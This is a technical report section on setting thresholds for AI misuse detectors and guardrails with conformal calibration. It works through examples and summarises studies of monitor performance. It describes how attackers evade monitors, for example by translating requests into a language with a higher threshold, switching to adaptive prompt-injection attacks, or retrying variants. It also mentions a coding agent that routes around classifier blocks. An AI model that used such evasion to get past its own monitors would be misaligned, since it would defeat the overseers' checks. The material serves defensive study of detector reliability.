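A bank's loss bound and a detector's threshold each mark a level that some number should rarely exceed, so Schmitt's buffer carries over to a detector with few changes to the formulas. The larger difference is that a bank learns its loss every evening, while an operator may never learn which requests were harmful. No published study appears to have tested regime-weighted buffers on a misuse detector, so the design in this section is a derivation, and its worked examples use invented numbers.

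### From losses to scores

The operator first has to choose which error to control, because that decides which past cases count.

| In the bank | To control false alarms | To control misses |
|---|---|---|
| Past trading day | Past harmless item | Past harmful item |
| Loss | Detector score | Detector score |
| Forecast of the loss exceeded on 1% of days | Forecast of the score that 1% of harmless items exceed | Forecast of the score that 5% of harmful items fall below |
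| Exceedance: a loss above the bound | A harmless item above the threshold | A harmful item below the threshold |
| Buffer added to the forecast | Buffer added | Buffer subtracted |
| Recent volatility | Language, product, customer group | Language, product, customer group |

The detector can compute a request's score at once, but the operator doesn't know whether the request is harmful. The forecast therefore estimates how high a harmless request could plausibly score in this context, and the detector flags requests that score higher. The buffer is calculated from the differences between past harmless scores and their forecasts, weighted as in the bank's case.

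If the forecast is the same for every request, it cancels out, and using a buffer is equivalent to setting a threshold directly on the scores. In an earlier example, the 990th smallest of 999 harmless scores was 0.62. With a constant forecast of 0.5, the buffer is the 990th smallest difference between score and forecast, 0.12, so the threshold is 0.5 + 0.12 = 0.62. With a constant forecast of 0.3, the buffer is 0.32 and the threshold is again 0.62. The forecast also cancels out with weights, although the threshold can then vary between contexts because the weights do.

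The buffer becomes useful when the base predictor forecasts a different score for each context. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) has the closest existing design, with one reference threshold for users' requests and another for the model's assistance. A single offset, chosen on harmless sessions, moves both thresholds by the same amount. Raising both references by five points would lower the offset by five, so only the gap between them matters. The false alarm target cannot determine that gap, because many pairs of thresholds produce the same overall rate.

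Adding a buffer also makes the units of the score matter, because the buffer is a distance added to the forecast. An ordinary conformal threshold depends only on the order of the scores, so it works the same whether the detector reports probabilities or their logarithms. If a detector reports probabilities and the forecast is 0.98, a buffer of 0.05 puts the threshold at 1.03, and the detector never raises an alarm. Log-odds avoid this problem because they have no upper limit. Even with log-odds, adding the same buffer in two contexts makes sense only if forecast errors are about equally large in both.

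### An example with two languages

Suppose 90% of harmless requests are in English and 10% are in Amharic. Most scores lie between 0 and 100. Scores for harmless English requests are normally distributed with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. Scores for harmless Amharic requests are also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation but a mean of 30. The false alarm budget is 1%, and the calibration set is large enough to ignore the finite-sample correction.

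| Method | English threshold | English false alarm rate | Amharic threshold | Amharic false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all | 45.9 | 0.5% | 45.9 | 5.6% |
| Forecasts of 40 and 50, shared buffer | 43.3 | 1.0% | 53.3 | 1.0% |
| Forecasts of 40 and 45, shared buffer | 44.1 | 0.8% | 49.1 | 2.8% |
| Forecasts of 40 and 45, weighted buffer | 43.4 | 1.0% | 51.6 | 1.5% |

In the second row, both forecasts are 3.3 points too low, perhaps because the company has updated the detector since it made them. A shared buffer of 3.3 therefore corrects both. The English data help set the buffer for Amharic, which is useful when labelled Amharic cases are scarce. In the third row, the forecasts understate the gap between the languages, and the shared buffer leaves Amharic speakers with nearly three times the intended rate. Regime weighting partly corrects this. In the last row, a case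 in the other language counts one tenth as much as a case in the same language, which lowers the Amharic rate to 1.5%. Lower weights would bring it closer to 1% but leave less data for calibration.

The higher Amharic threshold's effect on misses depends on how the detector scores harmful requests. Suppose harmful English requests average 65, again with a standard deviation of 10. If harmful Amharic requests average 75, the detector has shifted all Amharic scores up by ten points, and the thresholds in the second row miss 1.5% of harmful requests in each language. But if harmful Amharic requests also average 65, raising the Amharic threshold from 45.9 to 53.3 increases the Amharic miss rate from 2.8% to 12%. The detector would then miss far more harmful requests in Amharic than in English, even though the false alarm rates are equal.

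Real detectors show both kinds of change. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards, which are models that approve or block each step an AI agent takes. They used 1,220 labelled steps and translated only the user's original request. For Nemotron 3.5 30B, translation into Amharic raised the false alarm rate by 5.0 percentage points without reducing the share of attacks caught. For the smaller Nemotron Nano 9B, translation reduced the share of attacks caught by 7.4 points and the false alarm rate by 1.4 points. A lower threshold for Amharic might recover some of those attacks, since the false alarm rate could rise again without exceeding its original level.

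The same experiment shows that regimes are hard to choose. Translation into Swahili lowered Nemotron 3.5 30B's false alarm rate by 0.8 points, so a single regime for "less common languages" would average two opposite effects. Even one language can be too broad a regime, since translating a single instruction into Turkish raised the share of its steps that the guard TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%. Guards built on the strongest commercial models shifted by about one point at most. For them, weighting by language would mostly discard data, as volatility weighting did for the bank model that already followed volatility.

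### Similarity weights on toxic text

Opoku and Banahene (2026) ran the closest published test of the weighting in *PromptShift-CRC*. They gave 4,000 prompts to GPT-2, an early language model, and scored its continuations with a toxicity classifier. Before each continuation, a rule set a bound that the toxicity score was supposed to exceed 10% of the time. The prompts arrived in four blocks, sorted by the prompts' own toxicity, so the right bound changed with each new block.

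In the 150 prompts after each change, a bound fixed at the start failed 14.4% of the time. Recalculating it from recent prompts reduced this to 11.4%. Weighting past prompts by similarity, with recent prompts as a fallback, barely improved on that, at 11.2%. Only feedback brought the rate within budget, to 9.5% with the similarity weights and to between 9.3% and 10.0% with plain windows of three different lengths.

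The weights did not help, partly because they were almost equal. Opoku and Banahene measured similarity with sentence embeddings, numerical summaries of meaning that mostly group texts by topic. For a prompt from the most toxic block, past prompts from that block received only 1.03 times the weight of others. Narrower weighting separated the blocks but produced no consistent gain over a plain window with equally tight bounds. An operator should therefore choose regime features known to move the detector's scores, such as language or product, rather than rely on general text similarity.

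This experiment differs importantly from misuse detection because the outcome to be predicted was the classifier's own score, so the correct answer was available immediately and for free. Other related work implements less of the full design. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) weights past prompts by similarity but tests the method on exam questions, and *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) calibrates separately for each known source of jailbreaks without weighting.

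### When harmful requests become more common

Market regimes change how large the losses are. For a detector, the share of harmful items can also change, which affects some error measures but not others. The table shows 100,000 items screened by a detector with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate.

| | Prevalence 0.1% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 100 | 2,000 |
| Harmful items missed | 5 | 100 |
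| Correct alarms | 95 | 1,900 |
| False alarms | 999 | 980 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 9% | 66% |

Delivered harm rises twentyfold even though the miss rate stays the same. The alarms also become much more reliable, so a review team that tracks only their accuracy would think the detector had improved.

A budget on delivered harm can fail badly under the same change. With a detector that never flags anything, delivered harm stays within a 0.2% budget when prevalence is 0.1%, but reaches ten times the budget when prevalence is 2%.

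The same problem affects error rates measured on test sets that are mostly attacks. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that alter sensitive values in an AI agent's actions, such as the account that receives a payment. Its main measure is the share of all such values, attacked or not, that an attacker changes and the system lets through. In its benchmarks, attackers targeted 85% to 94% of the values, so this share is close to the miss rate. If attackers targeted only 1% of values, a system that blocked nothing would meet the 2% limit used in many of the tests.

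The false alarm and miss rates stay the same under label shift, in which the proportion of harmful items changes but harmful items still look like earlier harmful items, and harmless ones like earlier harmless ones. The false alarm rate is measured only on harmless items and the miss rate only on harmful ones, so neither depends on the proportion.

A real surge often brings a new kind of harm. Suppose 90% of harmful items are abusive messages and 10% are requests for help with hacking, and the detector misses 2% of the abusive messages and 32% of the hacking requests. The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. If prevalence then rises from 0.1% to 2% entirely because of hacking requests, the detector misses 613 items per 100,000 instead of the 100 in the table, and its miss rate rises to 31%.

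Harmless traffic changes too. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a larger increase for guardrails that compare texts for similarity. A threshold that raised no alarms on 192 harmless calibration replies flagged 8% of one model's replies and 36% of another's once the request templates and document formats changed.

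Weighting can correct for such changes if the mix of content changes but requests with the same content stay equally likely to be harmful. The operator weights each calibration case by how much more common its kind has become. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, considers a subgroup that grows from 0.05% of cases to about 1%. Each calibration case from the subgroup gets a weight of about 21, and a worst-case analysis would treat the whole calibration set as 21 times smaller. Pournaderi shows that with a 5% error budget, the set is effectively only about five times smaller, because the subgroup's share of cases is much smaller than the allowed error rate. With a 1% budget, the same formula gives a factor of 21, so growth in a rare group reduces the effective calibration set most when the budget is tight. The correction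 fails if the same words become more likely to be harmful, for instance because different people are now sending them.

### Which error to control

When harm is rare, a limit on the overall error rate, which counts misses and false alarms together, is as weak as a guarantee over all conversations. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact limit. If a method is wrong on at most a share α of all cases, and a share π of cases are of the rare kind, its guaranteed success rate on the rare kind is only 1 − α/π, or zero if that is negative. In the paper's group of lung cancer patients, 22.8% had the event that the model was meant to predict, so a 10% limit on overall error guaranteed correct calls for only 56% of the patients who had the event.

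Controlling one error at a time avoids this dilution, but scarce data affects detectors with a false alarm budget and those with a miss budget in opposite ways. When a bank has too little data, the method raises its loss bound, which is the cautious direction. Scarce data also raises the threshold of a detector with a false alarm budget, but this lets more harm through, and below the minimum number of harmless cases the detector lets everything through. With a miss budget, scarce data lowers the threshold until the detector flags everything. Similarly, when Li and colleagues calibrated separately on hospital patients who had the event, they had so few that the system sent nearly every patient to a human reviewer.

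For most operators, the practical choice is to set each regime's threshold with a false alarm budget and measure misses separately, because harmless cases are plentiful and guarantees on false alarms are more reliable than guarantees on misses. A miss budget makes sense for the few harms serious enough to justify collecting many labelled examples and tolerating many false alarms. If a regime has too few examples to calibrate its own threshold, the operator can use one from a larger group, but should state that the regime has no guarantee of its own.

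### The cost of finding missed harm

A bank gets a new score every trading day, whether or not the loss exceeded the bound, but a detector's operator usually gets labels only for flagged items, because those are the ones people review.

These labels are enough to estimate the false alarm rate. At 0.1% prevalence, nearly all items are harmless, so the number of false alarms divided by the total number of items is very close to the true rate. Reviewers can also estimate the rate at any higher threshold by ignoring the alarms that score below it. They cannot estimate it at a lower threshold, because nobody has labelled the items that score between the lower threshold and the current one. An operator who relies on reviewed alarms can therefore justify raising a threshold much more easily than lowering one.

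The miss rate takes far more work to measure. To claim with 95% confidence that it is below 5%, an auditor needs a sample of at least 59 harmful items, all caught by the detector. At 0.1% prevalence, finding 59 harmful items by random sampling takes about 59,000 reviews, or nearly 2,000 hours at two minutes each. Doing this separately for ten languages with the same prevalence would take about 590,000 reviews.

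Using the alarms that reviewers have already checked hardly reduces the number of items an auditor must check. At a 5% miss rate, only one in about 20,000 unflagged items is harmful, so the auditor would still need to check about 59,000 unflagged items, and find no harm, to make the same claim. Checking a larger share of the items that scored just below the threshold reduces the total if most missed harm is there, but it does little to find attacks that the detector scores as entirely ordinary.

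Some random sampling is therefore necessary. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) calculates an upper limit on a system's recent error rate from a small random sample of labelled items. With harm this rare, a small sample can show that delivered harm is below, say, 0.5% of traffic, but it provides almost no information about the miss rate.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) points out that monitoring the number of blocked items doesn't reveal missed harm, which passes as ordinary traffic and leaves the count unchanged. The paper instead uses small probes inside a safety classifier to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong. Its "regimes" are the classifier's two verdicts, safe and unsafe, not groups of users. In a simulation, the probes detected all ten campaigns of an unfamiliar kind of harm without new labels. But at the median first alarm, the campaign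 already made up 11.5% of traffic, so a rise from 0.1% to 2% might go unnoticed.

Labels also arrive late. Fraud may come to light only when a victim complains, perhaps a month later. If recency weighting reduces a case's weight by 1% each day, the case has lost about a quarter of its weight by the time its label arrives after 30 days. With the same delay, the calibration set would contain no labelled examples of a two-week attack while the attack was under way.

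### Coarse scores and wrong labels

A buffer works only if a small change in the threshold changes which items the detector flags. Market losses vary almost continuously, but many detector scores do not. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found that a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. Any threshold between those values flags nearly the same items. At a 1% false alarm budget, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to detect harm.

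Less extreme ties leave some of the allowed false alarms unused. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a 1% limit allowed 38 false alarms among 3,846 harmless sessions. The language model Kimi K3, which gave whole-number scores from 0 to 100, produced only 23 because of tied scores.

Averaging the scores from several runs can break ties. Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary at random and compared one run with the average of three. The number of distinct scores rose from 33 to 105, and the share of malicious emails caught rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the false alarm rate stayed at about 0.5%. This requires three model calls per email. An operator could also break ties at random, but the same email might then pass one day and not the next.

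Wrong labels can push the threshold up or down, depending on which error is being controlled. If some harmful items are included in the harmless calibration set, their high scores raise the threshold. The false alarm rate stays within its limit, but the detector misses more harm. This can happen when an operator saves money by treating all recent traffic as harmless. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, this shortcut does little damage. If 2% is harmful, a threshold that flags 1% of all traffic will miss at least half of the harmful items.

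Mistakes in the other direction are worse when harm is rare. Suppose a language model labels 100,000 items at 0.1% prevalence, finds every harmful item, and wrongly labels 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. The "harmful" set then contains 100 harmful items and 999 harmless ones. If those 999 score like typical harmless items, a threshold that flags 95% of the set also flags about 94% of all harmless traffic. Human reviewers can prevent this by checking the 1,099 items labeled harmful, which is far less work than checking all 100,000.

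A 1% error rate may be optimistic. The language model that Sandoval and Topcu used as a judge agreed with human labels on 92% of items in one dataset and 93% in another. Many of those items were harmful, so agreement on ordinary traffic could differ. Even so, an operator should probably measure the judge's errors on harmless items before trusting its labels.

### Users who react to the threshold

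Schmitt does not model how risk limits affect prices, which is reasonable for a single bank with easily traded shares. Ignoring how a misuse detector affects attackers' behavior would not be reasonable, because attackers adapt to the detector.

Regime-specific thresholds give attackers another way to avoid an alarm, because users choose some of the features that define a regime. In the two-language example, a harmful request that scores 50 in either language triggers an alarm in English, where the threshold is 43.3, but not in Amharic, where it is 53.3, so an attacker can avoid the alarm by translating the request into Amharic. It is safer to define regimes by features that are harder to change, such as the product a customer has bought. If the operator does use language, audits should look for harmful requests that move to the language with the higher threshold.

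Rahman and colleagues tested what happens when attackers change tactics. The score in this test relied largely on spotting text that an agent had copied word for word from an attacker's instructions. A threshold calibrated on such attacks failed when the new attacks left no exact text to match. Altered values got through in 4.8% of sensitive fields on average and 60% in the worst case, against a budget of 2%. Their own method, recalibrated on labelled examples of the new attacks, reduced the average to 0.04%. But the score could no longer separate attacks from normal use, so the system met its budget by intervening on 84% of harmless fields.

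## Three detectors calibrated to a stated error rate

A threshold is valid if it keeps the chosen error rate within budget, and useful if the detector then catches enough harm without stopping too much harmless use. The conformal guarantee covers only validity. For example, a system that stays within a 2% budget by intervening on 84% of harmless fields has a valid threshold but not a useful one. Three experiments from 2026 measured both validity and usefulness, mostly on harmful content. All three weight their calibration cases equally, so they test the method underlying Schmitt's buffer without its weights for recency and similarity.

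### One threshold on a verifier's score

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests the simplest design. While a language model writes its output, a second model, the verifier, repeatedly estimates the probability that the output so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a constant threshold.

One low estimate triggers the alarm, so only the lowest estimate in each conversation matters for calibration. That estimate can serve as the conversation's score in the rank rule, with the order reversed because low estimates signal danger. A 1% limit on false alarms then applies to the whole conversation, however often the verifier checks it. But the estimate has more chances to dip in a longer conversation, so longer conversations may well have an above-average false alarm rate.

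Schirmer and colleagues calibrated this threshold twice on each of three datasets, once for the average guarantee and once for the high-probability one.

| Dataset | What the monitor watches | What counts as unsafe | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems | A wrong final answer | A model trained to grade steps of reasoning |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | Conversations in which testers try to provoke harmful replies | An attack rated as successful | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier |
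| FineHarm | Single replies, checked as the model writes them | A harmful reply | A small model trained on FineHarm itself |

They compared the thresholds with e-valuator, a sequential test (Sadhuka et al., 2025). After each step, e-valuator divides the probability of the verifier's scores so far in an unsafe sequence by their probability in a safe one. In safe sequences, the true ratio averages 1, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Raising an alarm when the ratio reaches 100 therefore limits false alarms to 1% of safe sequences, whatever their length. The true ratio is unknown, so e-valuator trains a classifier for each step to estimate it. A second version of the test sets the alarm level from held-out safe sequences instead of using 1/α.

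Both calibrated thresholds kept the false alarm rate within the limit on every dataset. Only the first version of e-valuator failed, exceeding limits of 5% and 10% on solutions written by the model Mistral 7B. The most likely cause is error in the estimated ratio, because the guarantee holds only for the true ratio. The rank rule can't fail this way because it doesn't estimate a ratio.

Detection varied much more. The monitors caught nearly all harmful replies on FineHarm but fewer than 80% of successful attacks in the red-teaming conversations. Schirmer and colleagues attribute the difference to the verifiers, since only the FineHarm verifier was trained for its exact task. Another test supports this explanation. On the same mathematics solutions, they replaced the verifier with Mistral's own confidence in the words it wrote, which is available without running a verifier. At a false alarm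 budget of about 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to around 50%. The lowest budget in that test was 5%, so it gives little evidence of how either signal would perform at 1%.

The simple thresholds also raised alarms earlier. On MATH, they flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, well before e-valuator did. Timing matters for harmful content because the user may read the harmful text before the alarm, but in this experiment such an alarm still counts as a detection.

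The same method successfully controlled misses instead of false alarms on MATH. When the allowed miss rate was low, there were many false alarms, more for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for Mistral. Schirmer and colleagues connect this with Claude's larger share of correct solutions, 90% against Mistral's 26%. Any effect of that share must be indirect, because the false alarm rate is measured only on correct solutions. Claude's high share leaves few wrong solutions for calibration, which makes the threshold more conservative, and its rarer mistakes may also be harder to recognise.

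### Stopping before the harmful reply

In Conf-Guard, Zhang and colleagues include the timing in the guarantee. Let τ be the number of the last reply that the user sees, and τ* the number of the last reply before the first harmful one. If the model first gives a harmful answer in its fifth reply, τ* is 4. For a new malicious conversation, the guarantee is

P(τ ≤ τ*) ≥ 1 − α.

An alarm one turn late therefore counts as a failure. A conversation in which the model refuses every harmful request counts as a success, even if Conf-Guard never intervenes. In a stricter version, the system decides before the model replies, and the guarantee covers the event that no malicious prompt gets an answer.

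Most of the scores use only the latest turn. One is a safety classifier's log-probability that the turn is harmful. Another uses sentence embeddings to measure how far the turn is from the five most similar turns in a collection of harmless conversations. A third is the sum of these two. For these scores, earlier turns matter only because a single alarm ends the conversation for good.

Two of the classifiers could also read the earlier turns, but this did not reliably help. Zhang and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 with and without the earlier turns, using thresholds at which 5% of harmless conversations were wrongly ended. When it read the earlier turns, a larger share of attacks succeeded on five of six datasets, in one case 60.6% instead of 22.6%.

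Four of the six datasets come from automated attacks, in which one language model tries to get harmful content from another using one of 13 known strategies. The other two use attack prompts written by human testers and harmless conversations from WildChat. Each set of attacks has two versions, one with the target model behaving normally and one with it instructed to comply.

Zhang and colleagues found no violation of the guarantee across 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting, but usefulness differed greatly. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when each system wrongly ended 5% of harmless conversations.

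| Attacks | Target model | Best existing classifier | Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Told to comply | 56.2% | 47.2% |
| Written by people | Normal | 31.4% | 19.8% |
| Gemini against Gemini | Told to comply | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Gemini against Gemini | Normal | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4.1 against GPT-5 | Told to comply | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4.1 against GPT-5 | Normal | 5.8% | 3.8% |

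Attacks written by people were much harder to stop than automated ones. In the first row, the version of Conf-Guard behind the result could guarantee to stop only 44.5% of attacks at this rate of false refusals, compared with 97% for the corresponding version for GPT attacks on a compliant model. In the second row, the target model itself stopped many of the attacks. Only 51% succeeded even when a classifier was so lenient that every conversation got past its first malicious prompt.

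Conf-Guard improves on the best existing classifier most clearly on the human attacks, by 8 attacks out of 89 and 10 out of 86. On the automated attacks, the difference is one to four out of 208. The comparison slightly favors the existing classifiers, because each row uses the best of six, picked after the results were known, while Zhang and colleagues chose Conf-Guard's version on separate data.

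An operator could not simply pick the guarantee that goes with 5% false refusals in such a table. Zhang and colleagues use these figures to compare scores, and they advise fixing the target in advance, based on how much risk the operator can tolerate.

Malicious conversations are hard to collect, so Zhang and colleagues also calibrated on very few. The guarantee held with as few as 15, and 60 gave nearly the same results as the full set of 416. But the guarantee holds on average across calibration sets, and a single small set can produce a threshold whose miss rate is well above the budget. A 5% miss budget needs at least 19 malicious conversations. With exactly 19, the chance that the threshold's true miss rate exceeds 10% is 0.9 to the power of 19, or about 14%.

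The guarantee also depends on what is labeled an attack. In the automated datasets, the attacking model labels its own prompts and the target model labels its own replies. Three human annotators agreed with 95.5% of these labels in a sample. One published example begins with a question about sports rivalries. In the second turn, the attacker asks about unorthodox ways to unsettle an opposing team, and the reply mentions fireworks outside a hotel and a coach who turned off the visitors' hot water. That reply is labeled a jailbreak, and Conf-Guard gets credit for stopping it there. Many people would think it better to intervene between the fourth and sixth turns, when other detectors raised alarms as the attacker moved on to leaking fabricated private information and faking videos.

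Imperfect labels are still much better than none. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies an upper limit on the risk that a guardrail model assigns to the generated text. If the guardrail misses a kind of attack, the harmful reply counts as safe, and the certificate stays valid however much harm gets through.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption by calibrating on ten attack strategies and testing on the other three. The guarantee held in most cases but failed in some, for example with the small classifier Llama Prompt Guard 2.

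One detector in the study, GPT-4.1 prompted to act as a judge, could not be calibrated because it answers only "safe" or "unsafe" and so has no threshold to adjust. On the Gemini attacks against a compliant model, it ended no harmless conversations but let 72.6% of attacks succeed.

### Judges that answer only "block" or "allow"

Many commercial models leave operators in this position. Anthropic's interface for Claude returns no token probabilities, and OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) change the judge's instructions instead. Each wording of the system prompt gives the judge one miss rate and one false alarm rate. They aim to find prompts whose miss rate is provably within a set limit, and to choose from these the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests.

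Prompts have no natural order from lenient to strict, so the rank rule doesn't apply. Jawad and colleagues instead use Learn-then-Test, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and three co-authors introduced in 2021. It assumes that every candidate setting exceeds the error budget, and accepts a setting only if held-out data provide strong enough evidence that it doesn't. The error need not rise or fall consistently with the setting, so the method also works for measures such as the share of alarms that are false.

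The evidence for each prompt comes from a Clopper–Pearson bound. Suppose a prompt misses k of m held-out attacks. The bound is the miss rate p at which a result this good would have only a small probability β:

P(at most k misses in m attacks, if the true miss rate is p) = β.

If the true miss rate were higher than p, the observed result would be even less likely. Setting k = 0 gives the earlier rule that 59 attacks without a miss show a miss rate below 5%, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%.

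Testing many prompts makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. The first of the two procedures, CPS, generates 20 prompts from training data and tests them all on separate attacks. To keep the total chance of a wrong certificate at 10%, it tests each prompt at β = 0.5% (a Bonferroni correction). In the smallest prompt-injection dataset, with 149 held-out attacks, a prompt tested alone could miss nine attacks and still qualify for a 10% budget, but with the correction it can miss only five.

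An operator could instead keep the conformal risk control formula and accept that it may exceed the budget slightly. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the excess is at most on the order of √(log m / n) for m candidate settings and n calibration cases. Going from 20 candidates to 400 increases this term by only 41%, but halving the term requires four times as many calibration cases.

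#### Reusing the same held-out attacks

CPS can only certify prompts already in its pool. The second procedure, CRISP, writes new ones. In each round, a language model rewrites the best certified prompt to block fewer harmless requests, and the best uncertified prompt to miss fewer attacks. But if the rewriting depends on results from the held-out attacks, later prompts may fit those attacks too closely, and a low miss rate on them would be weak evidence of a low miss rate on new attacks.

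CRISP limits this with a procedure called Guess-and-Check, which treats each new prompt as follows:

1. It calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound from the training attacks. If the bound exceeds the budget, it rejects the prompt without using the held-out attacks.
2. Otherwise, it calculates the same bound from the held-out attacks. If the training bound is the higher of the two, it reports the training bound, so the search learns only that the check succeeded.
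3. If the training bound is not higher, it reports a rounded version of the held-out miss rate plus a margin, and tests later prompts more strictly.

Each check reveals so little that someone could in principle list every possible sequence of answers in advance, along with the prompt each sequence would lead to. Guess-and-Check divides the 10% chance of error among all these possibilities, so the guarantee covers prompts that nobody has written yet.

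The allowed chance of error falls from 3.7% for the first check to 0.03% for the eleventh, even if every earlier check succeeded. In the smallest prompt-injection dataset, which has 58 training attacks, the formula allows at most four checks at a 10% budget, because from the fifth check on, even a prompt that misses none of the 58 has a bound above 10%.

#### What the certified prompts caught

Jawad and colleagues tested both procedures on two datasets of prompt injection, which is text written to override an AI system's instructions. In BIPIA the attacks are embedded in documents, and in Deepset they come directly from the user. The table gives the results on separate test data for the two tighter budgets. A dash means CPS could not certify any prompt.

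| Judge | Dataset | Miss budget | CPS: misses | CPS: false alarms | CRISP: misses | CRISP: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | BIPIA | 10% | 6% | 16% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o mini | BIPIA | 20% | 12% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini | Deepset | 10% | – | – | 2% | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | Deepset | 20% | 5% | 3% | 13% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | BIPIA | 10% | – | – | 1% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | BIPIA | 20% | – | – | 14% | 15% |
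| GPT-5.4 mini | Deepset | 10% | – | – | 4% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Deepset | 20% | 9% | 1% | 5% | 1% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its miss budget, including those for a looser budget of 30%. Jawad and colleagues also made 50 new splits of BIPIA and ran CRISP on each. All 49 prompts certified at 20% and all 50 certified at 30% met their budgets, although the method allows up to one run in ten to fail. Their average miss rates were 9% and 15%, about half of what the budgets allowed, but that margin comes with extra false alarms.

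The dashes have different causes. Deepset is small, so a prompt can miss at most 3.4% of the held-out attacks and still qualify for a 10% budget. BIPIA has 903 held-out attacks, so a prompt can miss about 16.5% and still qualify for a 20% budget, but none of the 20 prompts for GPT-5.4 mini missed that few. More data could have raised this limit to at most 20%, so better prompts would probably have helped more, and CRISP did find one.

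The false alarm rates are high for most uses. At a 10% miss budget, CRISP's prompts blocked 42% and 22% of BIPIA's harmless documents. Even PIGuard, an uncertified classifier built to detect prompt injection, blocked 14% of the harmless documents and missed 15% of the attacks. At a 20% budget, CRISP with GPT-4o mini also blocked 14% of the harmless documents, and it missed 11% of the attacks. On this dataset, certification didn't make detection worse, but it couldn't make up for judges that often confuse attacks with ordinary documents.

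Two further datasets tested judges that read a model's output, with a 30% miss budget. On the first, which contained leaks of confidential system prompts, the judge's original prompt and the prompts from ordinary optimisers already missed only 6% to 17% of leaks. Certification therefore provided evidence that the budget was met but did not make the system safer. On the second, which contained leaks of personal information, the original prompt missed 52% of leaks, while the certified prompts missed 15% and 22%, with false alarm rates of 3% and 4%.

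Jawad and colleagues also tested a case the certificate doesn't cover, in which an attacker tries many variants of the same attack. They started from 30 BIPIA attacks and counted an attack as successful if any variant got through. With CRISP's prompt for the 10% budget, at most 7% succeeded after 100 attempts, compared with 80% with a prompt from one of the ordinary optimisers. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and its CRISP prompt also blocked 42% of harmless documents, so some of the resistance may come from blocking so much.

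### Budgets that no threshold can usefully meet

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) calculates when a budget forces a system to withhold much of its output. Its experiments use tasks such as extracting names from text and answering quiz questions, but the argument applies to any filter that withholds doubtful outputs.

Let μ be the error rate if the system releases everything, and p the share of outputs that it releases. The budget α applies to the released outputs, so they contribute at most αp to the overall error rate. Even if every withheld output is wrong, those contribute at most 1 − p. Hence μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), and the share withheld must satisfy

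1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

A 72-billion-parameter model had a 24% error rate at extracting names and would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to meet a 10% error budget. A 3-billion-parameter model had a 42% error rate and would have to withhold at least 35.6%. No calibration method can go below these minimums, and a system reaches them only if its score ranks the wrong answers below the right ones. If the score doesn't help identify wrong answers, the system can meet the budget only by withholding everything.

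Kotte tried three statistical bounds on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and budget. The most successful bound certified 80 of them (11%), and all 80 thresholds stayed within budget on test data. Most of the failures to certify were on tasks where the model's error rate was far above the budget. Combining several scores often ranked the errors slightly better, but it never produced a certified threshold where no single score could.

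A budget can also be too loose to have any effect, as when a delivered-harm budget is above the prevalence. *CORA* (2026) sets a budget of this kind for an AI agent's actions on a phone.

For misuse detectors, Kotte's minimum is usually tiny because harm is rare. If 1% of a service's conversations are harmful and the operator wants at most 0.1% of allowed conversations to be harmful, it has to stop at least 0.9% of all conversations. The main difficulty is ranking harmful conversations above harmless ones. On the human-written attacks against a compliant model, the version of Conf-Guard built on the classifier WildGuard still let 19% of attacks succeed when it wrongly ended 15% of harmless conversations. At that setting, about 0.23% of the service's allowed conversations would be harmful, more than twice the operator's limit.

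## Counting alarms per task in tests of AI agents

An AI agent that edits files or operates a browser may take dozens of actions in a task, so a detector that checks every action has dozens of chances to raise a false alarm. A false alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret until the operator specifies the alarm unit, meaning whether alarms are counted per message, conversation, task or account.

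Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which a classifier checks risky actions so that the user doesn't have to approve them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real actions. If errors were independent, a session with 100 harmless checked actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false block. But a block rarely interrupts the user, because the agent looks for another way to proceed and the system calls in a human only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Three false blocks in a row would almost never happen if errors were independent, but an agent that retries a similar action may well trigger the same error again.

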